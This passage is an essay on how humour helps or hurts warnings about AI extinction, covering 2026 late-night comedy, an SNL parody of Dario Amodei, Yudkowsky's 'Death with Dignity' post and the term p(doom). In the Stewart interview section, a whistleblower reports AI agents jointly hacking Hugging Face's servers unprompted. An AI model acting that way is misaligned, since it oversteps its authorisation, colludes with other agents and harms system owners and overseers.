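Surveys can also measure whether people change their minds. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to inform the public, described surveying people after they had read or watched something about AI and extinction. On average, 22% came to see AI as an existential risk and still did so later. Researchers gave them the material, so the rate is probably higher than it would be among people scrolling through their phones. But the method is simple enough for the next camp to use. If the organisers surveyed a few hundred strangers, having shown each of them one of the camp's funny videos, a serious one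 or neither, they would learn more than from another 6 million views.

### A documentary with 10 million views

AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has reached a bigger audience with a warning about extinction than either comic project is known to have reached. The charity reports that the channel's first documentary, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, has passed 10 million views. It had expected 50,000 at most. The film dramatises *AI 2027*, a forecast in which companies race to build AI that they can't control. Its presenter, the former actor Aric Floyd, tells the story calmly on a carefully lit set, and the film doesn't rely on jokes.

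Floyd told Abramovitch and Chen that the film cost about $126,000, including staff time, so it has now had roughly 79 views per dollar. That is well above the 33 that advertising would buy, and the views are of a long film about the danger itself. Most campaigners shouldn't expect to match it. One of the channel's own staff pointed out that a single hit is a poor guide to the average, and 80,000 Hours also promoted the film to some 500,000 newsletter subscribers. But the film shows that a warning about extinction can attract a very large audience without being funny.

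Fernandez thinks AI in Context mostly reaches the sort of people who already read about AI risk, largely men in their twenties and thirties with a technical background. With 10 million views, this is unlikely to be true of everyone who watched, though a view count doesn't show who they were. If he is right about most of them, comedy might still reach people the documentary missed.

The channel's second film, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler in 2025, had more obviously comic material. It has passed 3 million views, but it hasn't drawn more than the first film, which told a frightening story. The films differ in age and subject, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of humour.

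Despite these large audiences, the makers felt they had been "circling around" their central message, so in their third documentary they presented a whole argument for expecting extinction, based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They interviewed one of its authors for five hours. An early commenter praised the story and production but thought the film might be too technical for a general audience.

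## How comedians treated AI extinction in 2026

In September and October 2026, a resignation at Anthropic prompted American late-night shows, whose writers had no campaign to promote, to take up AI extinction. Previty (2026) reports in *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* that Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, left the company on 8 September and accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives". Coxon also said that people in the industry privately accept a real chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years.

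Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a grave essay of his own that month. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *美综艺节目恶搞Anthropic CEO* that he wrote that AI models were rapidly slipping out of control, and called for the leading companies to slow down together and for governments to regulate them. Comedians treated Amodei, who was still building the technology he warned about, very differently from the insider who had quit.

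### Jokes about the people in charge

Most of the comedy was about Donald Trump. In mid-September the president suggested that the country needed no new guardrails on AI because his own intelligence would keep it in check. Jimmy Fallon replied, "Well, I feel better" (Gilmour, 2026, *Jimmy Fallon Mocks Trump’s Claim He’s ‘SMART’ Enough*). The sarcasm only works if there is something to worry about, so Fallon took the danger for granted and mocked the idea that Trump's intelligence was enough protection.

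On *The Daily Show* on 21 September, Jon Stewart cited a whistleblower's warning that AI could extinguish humanity within a decade, according to The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart has a terrifying theory about Trump's AI obsession*. He then played clips of conservatives dismissing complaints that AI uses up resources, takes jobs and hacks into other systems, and asked what they would say if its name "wasn't Claude but Pedro". Next he showed the same people accusing immigrants of taking resources and jobs. He ended with the theory that Trump likes AI because he is an AI himself, and supported it with footage of Trump slurring his words and struggling with a bottle of water.

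Stewart treated extinction as real here, but he hardly joked about it. His best joke was about jobs and resources, which are easier to picture. This choice was probably sensible, because jobs did much better than extinction in Trippenbach and colleagues' survey. But a viewer who remembered only the jokes would remember a point about hypocrisy over immigration.

On 29 September the heads of the big AI companies went to the White House and signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding". He told reporters that the companies would "self-police". Jimmy Kimmel said that asking technology bosses to police themselves was "like asking the Terminator to stop" (The Daily Beast, *Kimmel Exposes Trump’s Perfect Metaphor for His Lack of Intelligence*). Jordan Klepper, hosting *The Daily Show*, compared the meeting to the Last Supper "if everyone there believed they were the Son of God", and took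 the agreement as proof that everyone was doomed (Welch, 2026, *'The Daily Show' Takes Down Trump's 'Morally Binding' Agreement With AI CEOs*). On *Saturday Night Live* (SNL) that weekend, Michael Che told viewers that the deal was morally binding, "You know, like the devil" (transcript in Christopher, 2026, *SNL Weekend Update Does Vicious Posture Joke About Trump*).

All three jokes target either the companies or a president who trusts them, and they take the danger as their premise. Nobody would find an unenforceable promise funny if it didn't matter whether the companies kept it. One other joke from that week didn't depend on the danger. *Jimmy Kimmel Rips Trump’s Push to Rename AI ‘Super Intelligence’* (Ray, 2026) reports that the administration wanted to rename AI "super intelligence" and that Kimmel said OpenAI must be "very excited". The joke is presumably that OpenAI has "AI" in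 its name.

Kimmel's line offers a premise but, unlike the plot of *Dr. Strangelove*, doesn't explain how anything could go wrong. Someone who laughs at it learns that the companies can't be trusted, and has to fill in the rest from *The Terminator*. That is unhelpful for viewers who already think of killer machines as something from films.

Klepper's conclusion, "We're all doomed," has a different weakness. It fully accepts the danger but implies that nothing can be done about it. If Kierkegaard was right that comedy depends on having a way out in mind, the joke lacks something comedy needs. Klepper's viewers, though, may simply have heard an exaggerated complaint about Trump.

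### When Jon Stewart stopped joking

The longest treatment was on *The Daily Show* on 5 October, when Stewart gave a comic monologue about AI and then interviewed Coxon. In the monologue he paired clips of AI executives promising an end to poverty and disease with clips of the same people stammering about what would happen to jobs or the human species. The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart confronts AI's cuddly little avatar of destruction* mentions estimates of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, and reports Stewart asking why anyone would let people with an obvious conflict of interest regulate themselves when everybody could just slow down.

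Jon Stewart suggested that money might be the president's motive. "What, did they give you millions of dollars or something?" he asked. After pausing for a correction, he added, "I'm being told they gave him millions of dollars." Boyle (2026), in *Jon Stewart Exposes Donald Trump’s Potentially World-Ending Grift*, also describes Stewart's reply to Senator Ted Cruz, who had said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Stewart offered a third option, no killer robots, and apologised in case somebody had already thought of it.

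Stewart's joke is better for a campaigner than most of those about the accord. Cruz's remark rests on the assumption that the machines are coming and that the only choice is whose they will be. Stewart exposes that assumption by pretending to be too dim to share it, and he leaves the listener with an actual policy. He is also partly the butt of the joke, which may soften the mockery for anyone who agrees with Cruz about China.

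The monologue finished with a visit from Jolly, the squeaky, rosy-cheeked mascot for Meta's AI agent, Muse. In Stewart's version, Jolly danced about while asking for power of attorney. When Stewart was unmoved, it switched to a gangster's voice and said they could do this the nice way or the hard way, which meant infiltrating the water supply and launching missiles. The sketch targeted Meta and made the point that something cute gets people to lower their guard against something dangerous. People who object to funny warnings have much the same worry. Stewart evidently thought a puppet-like creature could make the audience more suspicious, and perhaps it did, since it spoke the threat aloud at the end.

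When Coxon came on, Stewart asked when he had first seen the danger in his work. Coxon described how AI agents from OpenAI had hacked into Hugging Face's servers. He said they had worked together "of their own accord" and nobody had told them to do it. Austin (2026) reports in *‘More Sobering Than I Imagined’* that by the end Stewart said he was "dumbstruck" and the conversation was "more sobering than I imagined it to be".

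Stewart avoided the problem of Kierkegaard's clown by making it obvious that he had stopped performing. A comedian who says he has been sobered gives viewers a reason not to dismiss what they have just heard as part of the act. Coxon, who needed to be believed, didn't have to make the jokes. The Hugging Face break-in was also a helpful example because it had already happened, and only that summer.

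Pairing the monologue with the interview works less well once the show is cut into clips. Both went out on the same night, but the clips circulate separately, and a person who is sent only the dancing mascot doesn't hear the announcement. The interview on its own is a serious conversation with a whistleblower, which might have done just as well on a news programme, apart from the audience Stewart brought to it.

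In his last question, Stewart was shocked at how few people in the industry had spoken out: "Ten of you? Fifteen?" He seems to have meant that more of them should, but a sceptical viewer might reason that if thousands of people work on AI and only fifteen are alarmed, the rest probably know something the fifteen don't. Coxon would answer with his earlier claim that many insiders accept the risk and stay. Previty gives the example of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

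### *Saturday Night Live* and the man who warns

Coxon got a respectful interview, but *Saturday Night Live* parodied Amodei. On 26 September, Jane Wickline played him on Weekend Update, the show's mock news segment, as a shifty, stammering man who could barely finish a sentence without saying that AI was going to kill everyone. Michael Che, as the newsreader, kept trying to get him to name something good about AI. Wickline's Amodei had two personalities that argued with each other, like Gollum's in *The Lord of the Rings*. One had been through media training, and the other kept blurting out his real fears.

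Pearl (2026), in *I Urge You to Urge Others to Watch the 'SNL' Segment*, picks out the sketch's best line, in which the fictional Amodei insists that AI is not a weapon but a tool for building weapons, "and I urge you to urge me to stop". The joke works because it is so close to the real Amodei's position. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's man of the moment*, says the sketch captured why even Amodei's allies are frustrated with him. He calls for a slowdown while speeding ahead, on the theory that Anthropic is the best company to be in front.

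This is the only one of these routines in which the target is the person giving the warning, and it is much harder to tell whether it treats the danger as real. It seems to, because Amodei is ridiculous for believing in the danger and carrying on anyway. But a viewer could also laugh because they think nobody who really believed in the danger would carry on, so he can't really believe in it.

The first reactions to the parody were mixed. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei portrayed on Saturday Night Live amid rising concern*, took it as a sign that worries about AI had entered the mainstream. Strange (2026), in *SNL Roasts Anthropic’s Dario Amodei As Stuttering, Double Talking Doom Hustler*, took it as a sign that the public is "no longer buying the AI doom marketing". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and a long-standing critic of extinction warnings, replied to the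 clip with laughing emojis. Pearl found it "soothing" to see somebody funny pick apart Amodei's routine, and felt that some sanity had entered the conversation.

Pearl's word "soothing" would disappoint a campaigner, and it seems to fit the relief theory. But Pearl is only one reviewer, and the comfort may have come less from the thought that AI is safe than from hearing someone say on a national programme that Amodei's position is strange.

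### Has concern become normal, or do warnings look like marketing?

One solid fact supports Combs's reading. A parody only works if the audience recognises the original, so SNL's writers must have expected millions of people to know who Amodei is and what he keeps saying. The sketch is evidence that people are familiar with his message, but not that they are concerned about it. Comedians also parody television evangelists, and viewers can get those jokes without sharing the evangelists' beliefs.

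The sketch itself counts against Strange's reading. By Strange's own account, Amodei begs the public to stop him, and his evil inner voice interrupts and tells him to lie. The reassurance comes from the corporate half of the character. If the writers had wanted to say that doom is a sales pitch, the obvious choice would have been a calm man whose media-trained half keeps reminding him to sound frightened.

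Still, audiences don't always follow the structure of a sketch, and the suspicion exists apart from the sketch. According to Strange, some sceptics think the leading companies want regulation because it would shut out smaller rivals and freely available models. The warnings haven't obviously hurt business, either. Berkowitz puts Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of more than $100 billion, over ten times what it was a year earlier. Trump invited Amodei to a private dinner that same weekend, so Amodei still had access despite the mockery.

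It is possible to work out roughly what the suspicion would do to a viewer who accepted it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody gives a 20% chance that the danger is serious. They think an AI executive would issue a warning like Amodei's 60% of the time if the danger were serious and 10% of the time if it weren't. On hearing the warning, they should multiply their odds by six:

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.6}{0.1} = 1.5$$

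That is a probability of 60%. Now suppose they decide that such warnings are also good for business, so that an executive would issue one 40% of the time even if there were nothing to worry about:

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.375$$

The probability is now about 27%. The warning has lost most of its effect, but the viewer is still slightly more worried than before. The probability would fall below 20% only if the viewer thought executives were more likely to give warnings when the danger was not serious than when it was.

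The calculation also applies only to people who profit from AI. Previty reports that Coxon resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and that he still owns shares in OpenAI, which would presumably lose value if governments acted on what he says. His warnings are hard to see as marketing. A viewer who had learned from SNL to distrust Amodei would have no good reason to distrust Coxon, but many people will miss the difference and group both men together as AI people who say we're going to die.

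The rest of the season's comedy further complicates the marketing theory. Kimmel, Klepper and Stewart all encouraged viewers to distrust AI companies, but their jokes portray the companies as reckless, while in Strange's reading the companies are exaggerating. Distrust can therefore make people more worried if they think the companies are reckless, or less worried if they think the companies are exaggerating. Critics' reactions are poor evidence of the sketch's effect on viewers, because people who review an AI sketch for a technology site had mostly made up their minds beforehand. An experiment could settle the question by showing some people the sketch, some the Coxon interview and some an unrelated clip, then asking how serious they think the danger is and, separately, whether they think Amodei means what he says. If the sketch lowered only their belief in Amodei's sincerity, it would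 have harmed his credibility but not their concern about the danger.

### Satire against the warning

Comedians can also set out to make a warning look foolish. The best-documented case is the climate satire in *The Babylon Bee*, a right-wing American website. *All Scientists Forced to Retire After Realizing the Science Is Now Settled* (2025), a paper in *Science Communication*, analyses the site's articles to show how right-wing humour spreads climate change denial. The jokes followed the news cycle closely, clustering when media interest was high.

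The paper's title, apparently one of the site's headlines, is a good example. People who warn about the climate often say that the science is settled. The joke is that, taken literally, this means the scientists can go home. It doesn't dispute any temperature readings, but the reader enjoys working it out and comes away feeling that people who talk about settled science are pompous or haven't thought about what they are saying. The lawyers joke works the same way, so both sides can use the technique.

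An analysis of articles can show when mocking jokes appear and what they ridicule, but not whether they change anyone's mind, and many of the site's readers presumably doubted climate change already. The timing is the more useful finding for campaigners, because if such jokes multiply whenever a warning gets into the news, people hearing about the danger for the first time are likely to meet the warning and the mockery in the same week. The comedy routines of autumn 2026 also followed the news, appearing soon after the resignation, the essay and the accord. This suggests the comedians were mostly responding to existing public attention, which is another reason not to credit them with creating it.

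The joke about settled science would not work well for AI, because warnings about extinction usually come as probabilities. A man who puts the risk at 10% to 25% is hard to mock for being too certain. His hypocrisy is an easier target, as SNL found.

Jokes about AI extinction might divide audiences by party, as Kimmel's climate jokes seemed to. The issue had not yet split Americans the way climate change has, but most of the late-night jokes targeted Trump or his allies. By late September, a memo circulating at the White House described Amodei as the poster child of effective altruism, a movement that some conservatives had come to regard as an enemy. If the jokes do divide the parties, a season of them aimed at Trump could persuade many of his opponents that the danger is real, while persuading some of his supporters that it is just another thing his opponents say.

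## Jokes made by the people giving the warning

A late-night host can joke about AI killing everyone without believing it, and it hardly matters whether viewers know that. When somebody who seriously expects a catastrophe makes the joke, listeners have to work out whether the speaker means the warning. They may dismiss a real warning as a joke or take a joke for a serious forecast, and both have happened to people who warn about AI.

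### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, published a post on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who worry about AI. In its title, he announced that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment, the problem of getting a very capable AI to want what people want, or even try very hard to. He argued that since survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

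Much of the post is funny in a bleak way. Yudkowsky remarks that doubling humanity's chances would only take them "from 0% to 0%". But the central joke has an exact meaning, because he measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. If a project raises the chance of survival from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the dignity it earns, in bits, is

$$\log_2 \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

Raising humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one bit of dignity, although both figures round to 0%. Starting from 50%, one bit would raise the chance to 67%. Someone trying to earn dignity therefore does the same things as someone trying to save the world. When an imaginary questioner asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death, as the title seems to suggest, Yudkowsky answers, "Don't be ridiculous." Aiming for dignity changes the person's attitude, since they can earn a bit even if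 humanity probably won't survive.

The last questioner asks whether, given the date, it is all an April Fools' joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky replies, adding that it is a preview of what he might need to say later, if matters get that desperate. The questioner says that would be a relief. Yudkowsky answers that only the questioner can decide which mental world to live in, and should decide by working out what is true. When the questioner asks for someone to just tell them, he mentions that lots of "very serious people" think human-level AI is thirty years away. He expects people who find that persuasive to be happier and less disruptive if they keep believing it.

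Yudkowsky deliberately invited message discounting, which is usually an accident that campaigners dread. In the previous answer he had been discussing people who might do something desperate if they believed him, and he wanted to leave them "an easy line of retreat".

That is ingenious, but it fits badly with the rest of the post. A little earlier, Yudkowsky rejects lying to keep people calm, because if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say. "Why, of course!" is a small lie of that kind, even though careful readers will see through it. There is also no reason to think the readers who believed the post was a joke were the ones who would have panicked. Some were probably just new to the subject and went by the date.

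Most of the readers who replied seem to have believed the despair in Yudkowsky's post. One said it had helped convince them to work on alignment. Another swore at him and said that aiming for dignity amounted to giving up. A third said the post had brought them to tears. Jeffrey Ladish's reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, calls the framing demotivating and depressing, and suggests playing to one's "outs", a card players' term for the cards that could still win the game. These readers wouldn't have argued about whether the attitude was useful if they had thought Yudkowsky was only joking. But they were mostly regulars who knew his views, and he had used the phrase about dying with more dignity the previous November, in a discussion unrelated to April Fools' Day.

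Readers had trouble working out which parts of Yudkowsky's April Fools' Day post were jokes. Some asked whether MIRI had really adopted the strategy. A colleague of his at MIRI eventually posted an explanation, which Yudkowsky endorsed, saying that the title and the answer about April Fools' Day were jokes and the rest was sincere. The colleague also marked several possible readings of the post true or false, and said that MIRI had not given up and did not require its staff to be pessimists. Five MIRI researchers had answered a survey the year before, and their estimates of the chance that AI would go badly wrong ran from 66% to 98%. One reader replied that if even a colleague could only offer a best guess about the post's meaning, nobody should be surprised that others were confused.

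The same reader thought the confusion made it harder for MIRI to work with other groups. Nobody measured this effect, but it is plausible, because donors and allies need to know what an organisation plans to do more than they need to know an individual's mood.

### How "p(doom)" stopped being a joke

"P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. The term combines P(*A*), the textbook notation for the probability of an event *A*, with a word from comic books. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a LessWrong comment in 2009. Valuetainment, summarising a New York Times report, describes it as a former inside joke among AI researchers that caught on during the AI boom of 2023. According to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), asking people for their P(doom) became almost common, even outside Silicon Valley. Lina Khan, a former head of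 the US Federal Trade Commission, has put hers at about 15%. An Australian rock band still used the term as a joke in 2024, when it named its new record label p(doom) Records.

The flippant name probably helped the term "p(doom)" to spread. A researcher can casually ask a colleague for their p(doom), and the colleague can say "30%" without spoiling the mood or having to defend the figure. That looseness becomes a drawback when newspapers print the answers. Yudkowsky has advised people not to use the term. In *Yudkowsky on “Don't use p(doom)”*, a discussion of that advice, one commenter complains that it could refer to AI taking over, human extinction from any cause, extinction caused by AI, or the loss of everything valuable in the future, and that their probabilities are probably quite different.

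The term also hides what each person is assuming. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, and a 20% chance that it would kill everyone if they did. The overall probability is

$$0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$$

so that person could honestly answer either 10% or 20%. The published figures differ in just this way. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers only the next decade, while the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving gives 50% on the assumption that somebody creates superintelligence. A list that prints the two side by side makes Irving look five times as worried, which may not be true.

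A much larger audience heard these numbers in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but Axios suggests that most people hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

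Newcomers missed the irony in the term "p(doom)", which made the warning stronger because they took it as a safety alarm, while insiders had treated it as a familiar question. The jokey name could still count against the people who use it. Someone who learns that experts have a nickname for the probability of everyone's death may wonder how frightened those experts really are.

### Sam Altman's great companies

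In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, reported that Altman said on stage at an Airbnb conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". Much like the joke about the lawyers, this one moves from everybody's death to a narrow professional interest in it.

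Altman also said that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. People don't usually propose spending that much on a danger they think is imaginary, so the audience at the conference had decent evidence that he believed the danger he was joking about was real.

Most later readers have seen the sentence without that evidence, and they have disagreed about how to take it. Within days, Galef (2015) quoted both remarks in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extinction risks. Galef took the quip as a blunt warning in which Altman "didn't pull any punches". Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, called it "at least partially in jest" and placed it first in a collection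 of his more earnest worries, including that the bad case is "lights-out for all of us". TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Sam Altman* treats it as a premonition that has partly come true, because the value of AI companies has soared. Linternaute's *L'IA mènera probablement à la fin du monde* (2026) describes it as an old quotation that keeps resurfacing and can be chilling.

Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* complains that the quotation went viral without its date or its second half. It argues that Altman was acknowledging that powerful technologies bring both benefits and responsibilities, not making a forecast. The second half matters because it makes the remark a joke as well as a prediction. Restoring it doesn't withdraw the prediction, though, because "in the meantime" only makes sense if the end is coming. The $100 billion would be more useful context,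 since it shows that Altman thought people could do something about the danger.

The joke also sounds worse now because Altman's job has changed. It was wry when he was an investor talking about other people's companies, but from the head of OpenAI it sounds like a confession. *Saturday Night Live* joked about the same contradiction in Dario Amodei. Altman couldn't have known in 2015 how the line would sound ten years later, and anyone who jokes about a danger and then keeps working in the field takes the same risk.

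### Laughter at the White House

People can also laugh at a warning that its author meant seriously. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, Yudkowsky replied in *Time* magazine that six months was nowhere near enough. In the extracts given in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he says that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take thirty years or more, and that humanity would not get a second try.

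Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both warnings at a White House briefing on 30 March. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records no laughter at the first. Doocy said that a thousand of the world's smartest people saw profound risks to society and humanity, and Jean-Pierre soberly described the administration's existing plans. He then quoted an expert from MIRI as saying that without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who told him that his delivery was "quite something".

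"It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre answered that a comprehensive process was in place. People laughed again when Doocy repeated the phrase about everyone dying, and Jean-Pierre thanked him for the drama and moved on. The next reporter returned to the subject of an American journalist whom Russia had detained, and apologised for raising "a little more serious topic".

Yudkowsky plainly didn't intend any of this, but Doocy may have. His "Does not sound good" is a comic understatement, whether or not he planned it, and the official transcript marks the first laugh only after he said it. Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling*, which transcribes the exchange alongside the video, puts one laugh straight after "literally everyone on earth will die" and another after the question. If Mediaite has the timing right, some people were laughing at the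 warning itself, or at how Doocy read it out, but if the official transcript is right, they may have been laughing only at his understatement.

The mood in the room was also light before Doocy's turn. A reporter had just asked whether the president would throw the first pitch at a baseball game this season, and Jean-Pierre had laughed as she agreed that it was not a matter of life or death.

The laughter made Doocy's best question, "But is it?", easier to avoid, because a press secretary who treats the questioner as a performer doesn't have to answer him. It didn't prove that anyone thought the danger was unreal, and Jean-Pierre said the administration was taking the danger very seriously. The laughter also brought the warning some publicity. Mediaite wrote up the exchange as comedy, and *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023) used it to introduce readers of The Independent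 to the open letter and to MIRI.

### The case for saying it plainly

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people who warn about AI cause much of their own difficulty in being taken seriously. He thinks listeners are very good at picking up social cues, so they treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if speakers seem ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if speakers treat it as an obvious and serious threat.

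Soares objects to embarrassment and doesn't discuss humour, but many jokes express embarrassment. A speaker who begins, "I know I sound like a man with a sandwich board," has told the audience how to see them. The lawyers joke contains no such apology, because it takes for granted that the engineers are right. Soares's argument therefore counts much more against jokes about holding the belief than against jokes that assume it's true. Experiments on humorous self-disclosure give this some support, since joking about something unflattering made nearby statements seem less likely to be true.

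Soares supports the argument with his own experience. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest suggested that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, and that superintelligence might start to wipe everyone out in as little as three years.

He says the book is blunt, and he also cites the advance praise it received. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. People only distantly connected to the two men, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, mostly responded well too. But few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment.

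Five out of seven is impressive, but the group is tiny and the authors chose it themselves. Nobody sent a less blunt version of the book to seven similar people, so we can't tell whether the bluntness or the argument impressed the readers. A similar difficulty arises with SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. A friend who helped to write it concluded from the veto that even the mild version had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. He admits that the veto fitted both views.

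One commenter on the essay objects to speakers acting as if a belief is obvious when the audience doesn't share it, a criticism the commenter once received for a talk. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and they lose the chance to ask why anyone would hold the belief. The commenter would state the worry plainly but make clear which parts are contentious. Soares mostly agrees. He uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem, which a speaker can do politely, and he doesn't want anyone to pretend that something is obvious.

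Soares's advice depends on how the speaker behaves, so the White House briefing is a poor test of it. The vaguer warning got a serious answer and the blunt one got a laugh, but Yudkowsky wasn't there to give the blunt one himself and couldn't control how a reporter read it out.

Hubinger's public support for Coxon in September 2026 was a better test. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, adding that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. According to Axios, many people saw this as either a nightmarish communications blunder or calculated fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. Neither group accused him of joking. His plain wording had made clear that he was serious, but it left his motive in question.

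The computer scientist Cal Newport makes the second complaint at length in *Dear AI Companies*, where he calls such announcements "doom trolling" and compares them to Ford warning the public about its own trucks bursting into flames. This is a good argument against companies that issue warnings while building the product, but it has little force against Soares, who wants them to stop.

### Why people who believe the warning joke anyway

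Joking can help the people who do it even if it persuades nobody. Someone who works on extinction every day has to find a way of living with the subject. Some critics say that quoting a p(doom) mainly signals membership of a group that has thought seriously about AI. They intend this as a criticism of the number, but belonging to a group is valuable to people whose friends may think their work is mad. Laughing at the same joke can also give them company. One forum post parodied Yudkowsky's despair by proposing that humanity surrender on terms that gave the AI the universe and left people Iceland.

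There is little evidence that joking helps the people giving the warning. Studies of veterans' dark humour and surveys of students who perform climate comedy suggest that it does, but nobody seems to have measured whether AI researchers who joke last longer in the job. Gallows humour also doesn't suit everyone. One reader of "Death with Dignity" found it healthy, like noticing their feet on the ground, while another asked for guidance on the psychological harm of believing that humanity is doomed. Yudkowsky's colleagues and readers were choosing an attitude for themselves, and one commenter sensibly recommended trying several and keeping whichever worked, but a public audience gets whichever attitude the speaker has chosen.

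Never joking is also risky, because the speaker may look like a fanatic. Yudkowsky raises a similar concern in the April post, where he advises against running through the streets wailing of doom because it would link the belief with people who can't control their emotions. A joke can show that a speaker still has a sense of proportion, and in the experiments on status a short, harmless joke made strangers seem more competent. No experiment has tested whether people think a humourless speaker on extinction is a fanatic. The commenter who used the word "ideologue" was worried about misplaced certainty, which a speaker can correct by inviting disagreement. If an audience needs to see that the speaker can laugh, a joke about the conference coffee would show it without making anyone wonder whether the warning was serious.
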